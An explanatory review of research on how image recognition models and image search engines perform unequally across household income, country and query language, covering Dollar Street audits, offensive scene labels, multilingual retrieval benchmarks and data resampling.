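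Average accuracy across the six systems was about 10 percentage points lower for households with less than $50 a month, adjusted for local prices, than for those with more than $3,500. Amazon's service was about 15 points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All the people checking the labels lived in the United States. The researchers examined whether this affected the results and thought the effect was very small.

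They offered two explanations for the gap. One is that objects with the same name look different, as dish soap does across countries and incomes. In one of their examples, Microsoft's service labelled soap as "food", "cheese" and "bread". The other is that the same kind of object appears in different settings. A model trained mostly on images of toothbrushes in bathrooms may fail to recognise one in a home without a bathroom.

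DeVries and colleagues traced both problems to the training data, which came mostly from richer regions and from searches for English words. These tests measured recognition, but they also matter for search, because a photo of a cooking fire that scores low for "stove" will appear far down the results even if many people cook that way.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the first explanation in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. For each class, they chose as typical the three pictures that a standard classifier had recognised with the most confidence. Annotators then marked how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures differed from these, using a list of 16 factors such as colour, shape and background.

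Most factors were about equally common at all incomes, but annotators marked texture as a factor in 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes and only 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Unusual texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects were most strongly linked to the models' mistakes in poorer homes. Roofs varied most between rich and poor homes, while pens hardly varied. The classes that varied most with income also lost about three times as much accuracy as those that varied least.

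This supports the idea that appearance matters, but the comparison is inherently biased. The "typical" pictures were typical for a classifier trained on the usual datasets, so they probably came mostly from homes like those in its training data.

### Has the gap closed?

Models have become much more accurate since 2019, but they are still much less accurate for poor homes than for rich ones. Gustafson and colleagues counted CLIP as correct if any of its top five labels was right, and found that its accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes.

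Later results come from Meta's DINO models, which learn from pictures without captions before researchers fit a classifier to them. The test follows *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which averages accuracy within each of 289 households before comparing three income groups, so that homes with many photos don't count more than homes with few.

*DINOv2* (2023) reports a difference of 31.7% between high-income and low-income households, and 25.7% between Europe and Africa. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 23% and just over 14% for the next version. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams may have calculated the percentages differently.

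Google's SigLIP 2 did little to narrow the gap, although its overall accuracy on Dollar Street was 55.2%, up from 52.1% for the first SigLIP at the same model size and resolution. When Tschannen and colleagues split the results by income, they saw very small benefits or none.

*STAMP* (2026) describes a way to predict how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar pictures. On 1,600 pictures from Dollar Street, the models it favoured were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more on richer homes. Incomes in this sample ran only from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it provides little evidence about the poorest households. Still, the pattern agrees with Google's results. A better model is more accurate on pictures from poorer homes, but may not narrow the gap between them and richer ones.

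### When a home gets the label "slum"

A wrong label can also be insulting. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of homes with no people in them, so any bias had to come from the rooms. The study started with about 1,200 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, and six older neural networks that choose from a fixed list of places.

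One of these networks, ResNet-50, named 55% of its standard test pictures correctly but only 33% of the Dollar Street ones. All six did worse as household income fell. They were also less certain, with scores spread more evenly over several labels (higher entropy).

The fixed list includes nine labels that Greene and colleagues judged offensive for someone's home, among them "slum", "jail cell", "junkyard" and "ruin". At least one appeared in the top five labels for 27% of the pictures, though often not as a confident prediction, since a top-five label can have a low score. The labels were much more common for poorer households. At the same household income, the odds of getting one were about 4.5 times as high in countries with low human development as in those with very high development (e^1.50 ≈ 4.5). These groups are based on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education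 and life expectancy.

The researchers then gave the same pictures to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could answer in its own words:

| Human development of the country | Correct | Vague answer | Potentially offensive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |

Offensive answers were now rare, but vague ones such as "room" and "dwelling" were common for poorer homes. The vagueness could reflect uncertainty or a policy of avoiding offence. Either way, a kitchen labelled "room" won't appear in a search for kitchens.

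Greene and colleagues found a subtler bias in CLIP when they compared its embeddings of the home photos with its embeddings of 20 positive and 20 negative words. Photos from richer households were closer to words such as "peace" and "laughter", while photos from poorer households were closer to words such as "grief". Income explained only a modest part of the variation, but the bias could still tilt a search for "peaceful home" towards richer people's houses.

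The differences were smaller for homes prepared for guests. In about 1,000 pictures from Airbnb listings in 12 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 79% for countries with low human development to 82% for those with very high development, a difference that could be due to chance. It gave no offensive answers. Homes on Airbnb are probably more alike across countries than homes in general, so a room's appearance seems to affect GPT-4V's accuracy more than the country it is in. Current models may do better on all of these pictures, but the SigLIP 2 and *STAMP* results are a reason not to assume that the gap between rich and poor homes has closed.

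### Searching for "breakfast" in 50 countries

The audits discussed so far asked a model to name a picture. GlobalRG, the benchmark in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, tests search directly. It covers 20 concepts found in every culture, including breakfast, clothing, farming, funerals and marriage, but "house" is not one of the 20. For each concept, it has three pictures from each of 50 countries, or 3,000 pictures in total. Each model receives the English word and ranks the pictures.

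The benchmark measures relevance as the share of the top results that show the right concept. It measures diversity as the entropy of the countries among those results, divided by its largest possible value. Ten results from ten countries score 100. If one country appears twice and eight others appear once, the entropy is 3.12 bits out of a possible 3.32, which gives a score of 94. A second diversity score does the same for ten world regions. The table shows the scores for the top ten results:

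| Model | Relevance | Diversity of countries | Diversity of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 79.5 | 95.4 | 64.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 75.0 | 95.1 | 66.9 |
| TCL | 74.5 | 91.2 | 66.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 63.3 |
| CLIP | 70.0 | 94.2 | 64.6 |
| ALBEF | 70.0 | 91.1 | 64.6 |
| FLAVA | 62.0 | 95.0 | 66.8 |

The country scores are high in large part because every country supplies the same number of pictures. Ten correct pictures drawn at random from this collection would score about 96. A real index would have far more American breakfasts than Peruvian ones, and the same model could score much lower on it. The region scores are lower partly because the benchmark covers regions unequally, with 13 countries from Europe and one from the Caribbean.

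The relevance scores are also hard to interpret. The concepts include breakfast, lunch, dinner and "eating habits", and a picture collected for one of these could reasonably match a search for another. Some of the results counted as errors may therefore be acceptable.

A set of results can have a high country score and still show mostly one version of a concept. The top results for "breakfast" came from many countries but mostly showed eggs, sausages and toast, and weddings from different regions often had white dresses. The direction of the bias also varied. Funeral pictures were mostly European, while CoCa's farming pictures came from Africa and the Middle East and showed people working in fields. The benchmark's images came from Google Images searches for sentences about each culture's customs, so the collection may contain more distinctive scenes than ordinary ones.

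Image generators have shown a similar bias. In the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues, participants rated how closely houses drawn by OpenAI's DALL·E 2 resembled the houses around them. The prompts named no country. Participants in the United States and Canada gave the houses 3.95 out of 5, and participants elsewhere gave them 2.09. Newer generators don't seem to offer more variety. In the *GeoDiv* tests by Basu and colleagues, the score for variety in how objects look fell from 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.40 for version 3.5. FLUX.1 scored 0.42, and real photographs from the GeoDE collection scored 0.60. The *GeoDiv* prompts named a country, though, so the tests don't measure whose houses a newer generator draws for "house" alone.

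### Wording, scarcity and income

A photo from a poor household may be hard to find because the English label doesn't suit the object, because the model has seen few similar pictures, or because of conditions associated with poverty, such as dim light. Most audits measure the combined effect of these causes.

DeVries and colleagues noticed that Dollar Street sometimes labels things by their use. In poorer homes, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that richer and poorer homes each supply 50 photos labelled "refrigerator":

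| Photos | Found in richer homes | Found in poorer homes |
|---|---|---|
| Electric refrigerators | 45 of 50 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Cooling pots | none in the sample | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| All | 45 of 50 (90%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The gap is 42 points overall but 10 for electric refrigerators alone. The other 32 points come from what the label covers, and adding more pictures of electric refrigerators in poor homes would not remove them. Only a few Dollar Street classes have this problem, so its effect on the published gaps is probably much smaller.

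*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested the effect of wording directly by keeping the pictures and the model fixed and changing only the label. Using descriptions of what objects are for narrowed CLIP's income gap, which is good evidence that wording matters for CLIP.

Gustafson and colleagues checked whether people in different regions understood the labels differently. They showed 79 people in six countries the 18.1% of pictures whose labels annotators had disputed. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from other regions, so regional differences in meaning don't seem to explain much. But the check covered only disputed labels. It would also miss cases where everyone accepts a label but a model fails to connect it with the object, as might happen with an unusual stove.

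The DINO models show a large performance gap between income groups even though they never learned from captions, so captions in the main training data cannot have caused it. Wording could still cause some of the gap through the English labels, which enter only with the classifier that researchers add at the end.

The effect of scarce training pictures is harder to isolate. Gustafson and colleagues found only weak correlations, below 0.25, between a class's accuracy and its number of training pictures. This shows that having few pictures of stoves in total is not the main problem, but having few pictures of stoves in poor homes could still be. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with the same labels and number of pictures, changing only where the pictures come from. Experiments with geographic resampling come close.

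Income is hard to separate from country in Dollar Street. The dataset has 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, but *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) counts 45 from Canada and 4,704 from India. A comparison of rich and poor homes is therefore partly a comparison of countries. The incomes are also approximate. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) explains that they are based on households' own reports of their consumption and income, adjusted for household size.

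In the study by Greene and colleagues, GPT-4V's accuracy on Dollar Street depended strongly on household income. After controlling for income, a country's level of development made no clear difference.

The American data hold the country and its main language constant. In a sample of about 1,000 Airbnb pictures, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. Language and national borders can't easily explain that difference, but it might arise because homes in poorer counties are also rarer in the training data.

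## Does changing the language of the query change the pictures?

Changing the language of a query usually changes most of the pictures a commercial search engine returns. The reason is harder to identify, because the engine also uses the text around each picture and the user's location. Researchers can remove those signals by testing image models outside a search engine. In those tests, the size of the effect depends mostly on how a model learned its languages.

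### "Woman" in 42 countries

Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results*, searched Google in 42 countries and Bing in 22 for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman". They translated each query into the country's official language with Google Translate, sent it to the engine's local service and collected up to 100 pictures. They kept only those with a single face.

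Their software recognised copies of a picture at different sizes by shrinking each picture to 9 × 8 grey pixels and recording whether each pixel was brighter than its neighbour. They then compared countries' sets of pictures with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pictures two sets share by the number of distinct pictures across both sets. If two sets each contain 100 pictures and share 40, the index is 40/160 = 0.25.

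Search results for two countries had many pictures in common if the countries shared a language, and almost none if they didn't. Magno and colleagues attribute this to search engines indexing pictures by the text of the page. A Spanish query sent from Mexico can match a page in Spain, but a Portuguese query from Brazil usually won't. The overlap was strong even between different national services, so location alone seems to have mattered less than language.

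However, low overlap doesn't show that the pictures look different. Two pages of brick houses score 0 if no photograph appears on both. Google and Bing also shared few pictures when the query and country were the same, with an average index of 0.04 for "woman", or about 8 pictures in 100.

The researchers repeated the searches in English- and Spanish-speaking countries but accepted only pictures from sites under each country's own domain. The overlap almost disappeared, and the few values that remained, such as the one between Mexico and Spain, were below 0.1. The filter itself partly causes this, because a picture from a Spanish site can appear in the Mexican results only if a Mexican site has a copy.

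The filter also changed who appeared in the pictures. According to software that guesses race from faces, the share of black women rose for almost all the queries in Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, and fell for almost all of them in Argentina and Australia. The software makes mistakes, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The changes suggest that an unfiltered English search in Nigeria showed a smaller share of black women than Nigerian sites did. English is an official language of Nigeria, but most of the pictures that matched the query probably came from other countries.

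### Occupations and "person"

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2021), in *Dataset Diversity*, tried to measure how different the pictures look. They searched Google for "CEO", "engineer", "nurse", "politician" and "school teacher" in nine pairs of a language and a region, such as Hindi in South Asia and Swahili in sub-Saharan Africa. They used a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, to make each search appear local. They collected 150 pictures per search, cropped the faces and chose 20 at random, which gave 900 faces.

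A neural network turned each face into a series of numbers, and the researchers scored each pair of faces as

score = 1 − cosine similarity.

Identical pictures score 0 and unrelated ones score 1, so a higher score means the faces are less alike. The average was 0.9803 for faces from the same search and 0.9885 for faces from different language-region pairs. The gap was widest for "CEO" (0.9644 and 0.9846) and narrowest for "engineer" (0.9925 and 0.9939). In 30 of the 45 searches, the faces were more alike than faces from different pairs were on average.

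The gap of 0.008 is tiny, and it may come from the calculation. Mandal and colleagues describe comparing each face with the others in its set, but their published pseudocode also compares each face with itself, which always scores 0. In a set of 20, that would be 20 of the 400 comparisons. Without them, the average within a set would be 0.9803 × 400/380 ≈ 1.03, which is higher than the average across sets and would reverse the result. If the actual code followed the pseudocode, these scores don't show that changing language and region made the faces more varied. The examples they print do look clearly different, such as the results for "CEO" in Arabic from the United Arab Emirates and in English from the United Kingdom.

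In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 countries that November. They used a VPN for the searches and had an assistant count the men and women in the first 100 results. They chose "person" because even languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, have a single form for it (*persona*).

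About 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey were men, compared with about half for Iceland and Finland and 30% for Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality tended to show more men, with correlations of 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. Results in languages with and without grammatical gender did not clearly differ. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the proportions of men in the two rounds, three months apart, correlated at only 0.60, so a difference between two particular countries could easily be temporary.

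The same study found that such pages can change what people picture. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans made-up results pages for obscure occupations such as "peruker", a maker of wigs. Participants chose a woman as more likely to have the occupation 58% of the time when half the people on the page were women, but 31% of the time when 90% were men. The effect would probably be smaller for "house" or "child", since people already have a firm idea of what those look like.

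Translation can also change a query's meaning. Ochigame and Ye's *Search Atlas* (2021) presented a tool that shows how search results differ across borders. ArnoldIT's *Search Atlas Demonstrates Google Search Bias by Location* (2021) quotes a journalist's account of one of the tool's maps, which shows image results for "God". According to that account, searches in Europe and the Americas returned a bearded Christian God, those in parts of Asia returned the Buddha, and those in the Gulf region and north-east Africa returned the name Allah written in Arabic.

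A Google spokesperson attributed this difference to the company's translation service, which turns "God" into words with narrower meanings in some languages, such as "Allah" in Arabic. The pictures would then differ because the words differ in range of meaning. But Arabic-speaking Christians also call God "Allah", so in Arabic the difference may come more from which pictures usually accompany the word.

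### Page text and location

None of these audits was designed to compare pictures of houses or children, or can isolate the effect of label normalisation. Mandal and colleagues changed language and region together, as did Vlasceanu and Amodio. When a Turkish search from Turkey returns more pictures of men than a Finnish search from Finland, the cause could be the word, the user's location, the pages in each language or the image model.

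Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, audited four search engines using only English queries from London, Ohio and northern California, to avoid confusing the effects of language and region. They ran 240 automated browsers, with ten making the same searches at the same time under each set of conditions, because even identical searches can return different results. Google tells users that time may be one of the biggest reasons, since new pages keep entering the index. An auditor who searches in English on Monday and in Thai on Thursday may therefore record differences that language didn't cause.

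A better design varies the language and the location separately. *Do you see*, a study of Google image searches about Covid-19 in four regions of Europe, treats them as two sources of variation and finds that users saw the pandemic differently depending on where they lived. But even this design doesn't separate the effect of the page text from that of the image model.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that an engine's model has fully merged บ้าน and "house", so that both words give a brick house 0.80 and a stilt house 0.75. The engine adds 0.10 if the query word is on the picture's page and 0.04 if the page comes from the user's country. The brick house is on an American page in English, and the stilt house is on a Thai page in Thai:

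| Query and location | Brick house | Stilt house |
|---|---|---|
| "house" in Boston | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| "house" in Bangkok | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| บ้าน in Boston | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| บ้าน in Bangkok | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Changing the language of the query reverses the order in both cities, while changing the location never does. An auditor would correctly conclude that the language matters. The model treats the two words identically, so the whole effect comes from the text on the pages. An outsider cannot make the engine ignore that text, so only the company could run the decisive test on its own engine.

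The balance between these signals may also have changed since 2016. Pearce et al. (2026), in *From authority to similarity*, examined results about climate change and biodiversity loss in six countries and found that Google Images showed a narrow, similar range of pictures in all of them. They attribute this to a shift from ranking by web links to ranking by computer vision. If they are right, how a model processes words and pictures influences results more than it used to. However, they infer the cause from the results, and publishers everywhere may choose the same kinds of picture for climate change because it is a global news topic, whereas pictures of houses could still vary more between countries.

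### One word and three pictures

When researchers test a model alone, it ranks the same pictures for every query, without page text or location. The most direct test of this kind is 3XCM, the benchmark behind the 51% and 41% quoted earlier for CLIP. To build it, Saengsukhiran and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to suggest concepts and narrowed them to 138. They then searched DuckDuckGo for phrases such as "train Japan", in English and in the local language, for 16 countries. After removing duplicates, they had 11,724 entries, including 86 for the concept "house" and 69 for "child". They do not report separate scores for either concept.

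The overall results of the three-image test hide very large differences between languages. The table compares CLIP-L/14 with two later models. XLM-R-L/14 is a version of Multilingual CLIP, whose text encoder learned to copy an English one. GME-Qwen2-7B is an embedding model built on Qwen2-VL, a language model that also processes images. "Right" means the right object from another culture, and "local" means the wrong object from the culture of the query's language. The remaining choices were unrelated pictures.

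| Query language | CLIP: right / local | XLM-R: right / local | GME: right / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 96% / 1% | 90% / 4% | 95% / 2% |
| French | 76% / 18% | 88% / 7% | 90% / 6% |
| Chinese | 25% / 66% | 92% / 4% | 95% / 3% |
| Thai | 10% / 85% | 93% / 4% | 91% / 7% |
| Hindi | 6% / 88% | 89% / 4% | 86% / 10% |
| Swahili | 28% / 57% | 80% / 9% | 55% / 34% |
| Yoruba | 24% / 55% | 40% / 25% | 30% / 56% |
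| All 16 countries | 51.24% / 40.78% | 85.53% / 6.84% | 84.63% / 11.26% |

Guessing would give 33% in each column. CLIP does far worse than that in Thai and Hindi, so the association between script and country pushes it toward wrong answers.

The researchers summarise this tendency as

self-preference = share of local wrong choices / share of right choices.

CLIP's score is 0.80 overall (40.78/51.24) but 15.88 in Hindi. XLM-R's score is 0.08. The ratio ignores unrelated choices, so a model with a low score may still often miss the right object.

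Training on one more language helps mainly with that language. A version of CLIP trained on Chinese data chose the right object for 93% of Chinese queries, up from 25%. Its accuracy in Japanese also rose, from 31% to 84%, which the researchers attribute to characters the two languages share. But its accuracy in Thai reached only 22%, and in German it fell from 52% to 40%.

The problem appears to come mostly from the text embeddings. In CLIP, words in non-Latin scripts cluster by language, away from words in Latin script. Saengsukhiran and colleagues found that the correlation between how tightly each language's words cluster and the self-preference score averaged 0.68 across seven models, compared with 0.18 for the clustering of pictures by country.

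The average correlation is less reliable than it seems. The correlations are above 0.9 for the two XLM-R models, but mostly because of Yoruba, the only language that stands out on either measure. For the Chinese version of CLIP, the correlation is −0.26. Yoruba is still informative because XLM-R's alignment training did not include it. The model finds the right object for 93% of Thai queries but only 40% of Yoruba queries.

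The three-image test leaves out pictures that match both the word and the query's culture, so it measures how often a model chooses a picture of the wrong thing, not whether it ranks local examples of the right thing higher. XLM-R's low self-preference score therefore means that it rarely chooses a Thai dance when the query is the Thai word for "train", but it could still rank Thai trains above American ones.

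### When the query names another country

The six-image test comes closer to measuring a preference for local pictures. The query adds a cultural descriptor, as in "train of Japan" written in Thai, and the model chooses among a Japanese train, a Thai train, a train from a third country such as Britain, a Japanese picture without a train, a Thai picture without a train, and an unrelated picture.

The useful comparison is between the Thai train and the British train. Both are wrong answers because neither is Japanese. If the language of the query had no influence, a model that ignored the word "Japan" should choose them about equally often.

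| Model | Named country | Query language's culture | Another culture | Local share of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 43.05% | 29.83% | 5.30% | 85% |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 59.75% | 20.84% | 10.79% | 66% |
| Jina-E-v4 | 57.76% | 19.59% | 13.62% | 59% |
| XLM-R-L/14 | 77.83% | 7.21% | 6.85% | 51% |

The percentages in the table cover only pictures of the right object. When GME's picture didn't match the named country, it matched the culture of the query's language almost twice as often as another culture. Poor knowledge of the language cannot easily explain this, since the model still found the right object. For XLM-R, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as expected of a text encoder trained to reproduce English embeddings.

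The pull toward the matching culture also varies by language. For Thai queries, GME chose the Thai version 28.51% of the time and another culture's version 9.76%. For English queries paired with the United States, it chose the US version 11.60% of the time and another culture's version 17.81%. One possible reason is that English captions accompany pictures from all over the world, so English text is a weaker sign of any one country.

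This is still indirect evidence about a search for บ้าน, because every query in the six-image test names a country, and choosing the local picture counts as a mistake. A more direct test could use the pictures in 3XCM to give a model one Thai house and one American house, then compare how often the Thai house wins for บ้าน and for "house". It would also help to include SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, which were trained on captions in their original languages and are not among the ten models tested. They might favor local pictures more than XLM-R does without making CLIP's errors.

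The results also show how well users can correct a search by naming a country. The researchers measured the change in a picture's score when they added the descriptor:

drift = similarity to "train of Japan" − similarity to "train".

For the correct picture, CLIP's average drift was 0.049 for American English queries but only 0.002 for Thai ones and −0.002 for Hindi ones, so adding a phrase like "of Japan" in Thai had almost no effect. In the six-image test, CLIP chose a Thai picture for 97% of Thai queries, though every query named a country other than Thailand. The Thai picture showed the right object for 58% of queries and something else for 39%. XLM-R had a drift of 0.040 in Thai and GME had 0.050, so both responded to the country's name. The sizes of the drifts are not comparable between models because each model spreads its scores differently.

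When the better models missed the object, they usually still returned an image from the right country. For queries like "train of Japan", GME returned the right country but the wrong object, such as sushi, 6.81% of the time, and got both wrong, such as with a Thai dance, only 1.38% of the time. CLIP got both wrong more often (12.56%) than it got only the object wrong (8.54%).

Longer queries did not help either. Phrases such as "a picture of a train for my homework" lowered CLIP's accuracy in the three-image test by 6 to 9 percentage points, while the accuracy of most newer models changed by less than 4 points. Saengsukhiran and colleagues also instructed the models built on language models to focus on meaning and ignore the language of the text. This hardly changed the results, so search engine builders probably cannot remove the association with such an instruction.

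### From a picture to captions

Saengsukhiran and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, in which a model receives a picture and ranks captions in 36 languages. They call the tendency to put widely used languages first prevalence bias. If *q*ᵢ is the share of the top captions in language *i*, the basic score is

score = (1/36) × [log(1/(36*q*₁)) + log(1/(36*q*₂)) + … + log(1/(36*q*₃₆))].

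According to the paper's text, one aligned model, XLM-R-B/16plus, has near-zero prevalence bias, but the paper's table lists a score of 12.65 for the top ten captions. The two can be reconciled because 12.65 is near the lowest possible score. Ten captions can cover at most ten languages, so at least 26 languages have a share of zero, and the software replaces each zero with a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is one billionth, which reproduces an example in the paper, the score runs from about 12.0, when the ten captions are in ten languages, to 16.6, when they are all in one.

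A score of 12.65 is therefore close to the minimum and corresponds to about nine languages among the ten captions. CLIP's 15.39 corresponds to about three. With 99 captions, every language can appear, and the scores fall to 2.01 and 13.63. The 12.65 is more accurately described as "near the lowest possible" than "near zero", but there is still a large gap between the models.

These scores don't measure whose houses appear. A model could treat captions in 36 languages equally and still put American houses first for all 36 translations of "house". The finding fits the rest of the study, in which explicit alignment reduces the influence of language. Whether a search engine should reduce it that much depends on the standard of fairness its builders choose.

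### Thirteen languages and one image encoder

de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, asked where in a picture a word points. They took 210 street photographs and 11 words, including "building", "road" and "bicycle", in 13 languages. For each word, the software compared the text embedding with each small patch of the photograph and marked the area with the highest scores. The image encoder was the same for every language, so any difference had to come from the text.

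They measured agreement with English as

overlap = area marked in both languages / area marked in either language.

If the areas marked for two languages have ten patches each and share eight, their overlap is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. In the larger of two models, the average overlap was 0.61 for nine widely used languages and 0.46 for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish. Even for languages such as French and Spanish, the marked parts of the same photograph therefore differed noticeably.

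The highest score anywhere in the photograph changed much less, still averaging 91% of the English score in Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish. A high score for a translated word is therefore poor evidence that the model has located the same thing. De Curtò and colleagues suggest sending a query in several languages and rejecting results that differ between them. This could catch mistakes, but in a search for houses it might also remove pictures that match the word in only one language.

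The larger model did not close the gap. Its overlap with English was higher than the smaller model's in Arabic (by 0.033) but lower in Basque (by 0.056) and Luxembourgish (by 0.076). The researchers suggest that Basque and Luxembourgish were too rare in the training data for a larger model to help. Both the text and image encoders were larger, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

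The researchers describe the low overlap as activation in the wrong region, but they compared each language only with English, not with regions that people had marked. When the Basque and English words for "road" activate different regions, the Basque word could be the one that activates the road. The result shows that the text encoder responds differently to translations, but not that a particular response is wrong.

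These XLM-R models also differ from the similarly named ones in 3XCM. They learned directly from web pictures and captions in many languages, while the 3XCM models learned by copying an English encoder. The low overlap here therefore does not contradict XLM-R's strong results in 3XCM. The probe also does not measure ranking. Two words could mark different parts of every photograph and still rank the photographs in the same order.

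### Asking about pictures in Chinese

A related study looked at models that answer questions about a picture. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, defined Western bias as

bias = score on Western examples / score on East Asian examples.

A bias of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the model does twice as well on the Western examples. The tests covered naming household objects, answering questions about photographs, and choosing the emotion that Western or Chinese viewers had assigned to a work of art. Almost all the existing models had a Western bias. Asking in Chinese reduced it in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

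To find out why, the researchers trained their own models, pairing the same image encoder with either Llama 2, a language model trained mainly on English text, or Baichuan 2, one trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. On questions about photographs, switching from English to Chinese lowered the Baichuan model's bias from 1.45 to 1.17, while the Llama model's bias hardly changed. On questions about emotions in art, the switch lowered bias from 1.98 to 1.16 with Baichuan and from 2.20 to 1.82 with Llama.

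The bias ratio also falls if a model gets worse on Western pictures. If its score on them dropped from 60% to 47% while its score on East Asian pictures stayed at 40%, the ratio would fall from 1.50 to about 1.17. The tests measure recognition and interpretation, so they don't show whether a Chinese query would return more pictures of Chinese houses.

The comparison suggests that a model can write fluent Chinese without using much of what Chinese speakers know about a scene. When the researchers added Chinese only at the stage where they connected the image encoder to the language model, results did not consistently improve on household objects or questions about photographs. The Chinese captions and instructions at that stage were machine-translated from English and paired with the same pictures.

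## Does training on more languages and more places reduce the bias?

Training a model on pictures from more places, with captions in more languages, usually makes it somewhat better at naming things in unfamiliar settings. There is much less evidence that it changes which pictures come first in a search, even though it is the obvious remedy if a model ranks American houses first because most of its training pictures were American.

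### Facebook's photo descriptions

*Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) describes how Facebook applied both remedies in a January 2021 update to its software that writes alt text for photos posted without any. The first version, from 2016, was trained on hand-labelled pictures and recognised 100 concepts. The new one was trained on billions of public Instagram photos and their hashtags, and recognised more than 1,200. Engineers then fine-tuned it on photos sampled "across all geographies", using translations of hashtags in many languages.

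The translations probably all mapped to one list of concepts, which would make this label normalisation. A photo tagged only #शादी could then count as an example of "wedding". The company's 2019 plan used hashtag embeddings, which would have given the two words separate positions.

Facebook said the new models were more accurate and more inclusive. For example, they could now recognise weddings partly from traditional clothes, not just from white dresses. The company also evaluated its concepts by gender, skin tone and age. But it published no accuracy figures for any country or group, so outsiders can't tell how many Indian weddings the software still missed.

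Facebook included only concepts that met a high threshold of precision, the share of a model's labels that are correct. That makes sense for blind users, who had asked for accuracy above all, but a model with high precision can still miss far more images from one country than from another. Suppose the software labels 90 of 100 American weddings and 30 of 100 Indian ones, and never calls anything else a wedding. Precision is 100% for both countries, but recall, the share of weddings that get the label, is 90% for the United States and 30% for India.

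The product lists the concepts that fit a given photo rather than ranking photos for a query, so even perfect descriptions wouldn't determine which wedding photo comes first when someone types "wedding".

### Weighting photos by place

Facebook did not publish its sampling method. The standard way to resample by place is to give each photo a weight:

weight = target share / observed share.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 photos come from the United States and 100 from Thailand, and a developer wants half the training examples to come from each country. Each American photo gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each Thai photo gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so training uses a Thai photo nine times as often as an American one.

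This corrects the shares without adding a single new Thai house. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360, so the 1,000 weighted photos are about as useful for estimating an average as 360 unweighted ones. The formula applies only loosely to neural networks, but they have the same problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 photos were Thai, each would need a weight of 50, and the model might just memorise those ten houses.

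Resampling also requires knowing where each photo comes from, and this is rarely known for web pictures. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) resampled by language instead, raising seven rare languages to 1% of the training data each. Hindi started at 0.267%, so it needed a weight of about 3.7. Telugu, at 0.036%, needed 28, and Māori, at 0.001%, needed about 1,000. Even in a collection of 100 billion pairs, 0.001% is about a million, so a training run of 100 billion examples would use each Māori pair roughly 1,000 times.

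Retrieval improved in the seven languages and got slightly worse in the others. But language is a poor substitute for place, because giving Hindi more weight does not help Indian websites in English, and it helps a Hindi page about a hotel in Paris as much as one about a village house.

### New pictures instead of repeats

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding new pictures by training models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, with no filter for language or quality. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was used 100 times and the largest only once.

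The table compares training on 10 billion pairs with training on 100 billion, as tested on Dollar Street. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's image embeddings, using ten photos per country, to test whether the embeddings could be used to identify where a photo came from. The income gap is the difference in naming accuracy between the richest and poorest of four income groups.

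| Model size | Names the item | Identifies the country | Income gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48.1% → 48.4% | 24.2% → 27.9% | 29.9 → 29.0 |
| Medium | 51.9% → 51.0% | 35.9% → 41.7% | 29.8 → 30.4 |
| Large | 51.4% → 52.6% | 40.9% → 46.3% | 33.0 → 32.1 |

The extra pictures clearly helped the models distinguish countries but hardly helped them name household items, and the income gap barely changed. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant gain in cultural diversity, but their calculation pools the two kinds of test, and on Dollar Street nearly all the gain comes from identifying countries. Their conclusion that more data reduces disparities holds better for GeoDE, a collection of photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. There, the medium model's gap between its best and worst regions fell from 4.0 to 2.8 points.

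A model that distinguishes Thai houses from American ones could help a search engine answer "house in Thailand". The engine could also use that model to put either kind first for "house", so distinguishing places more accurately doesn't determine the order of the results.

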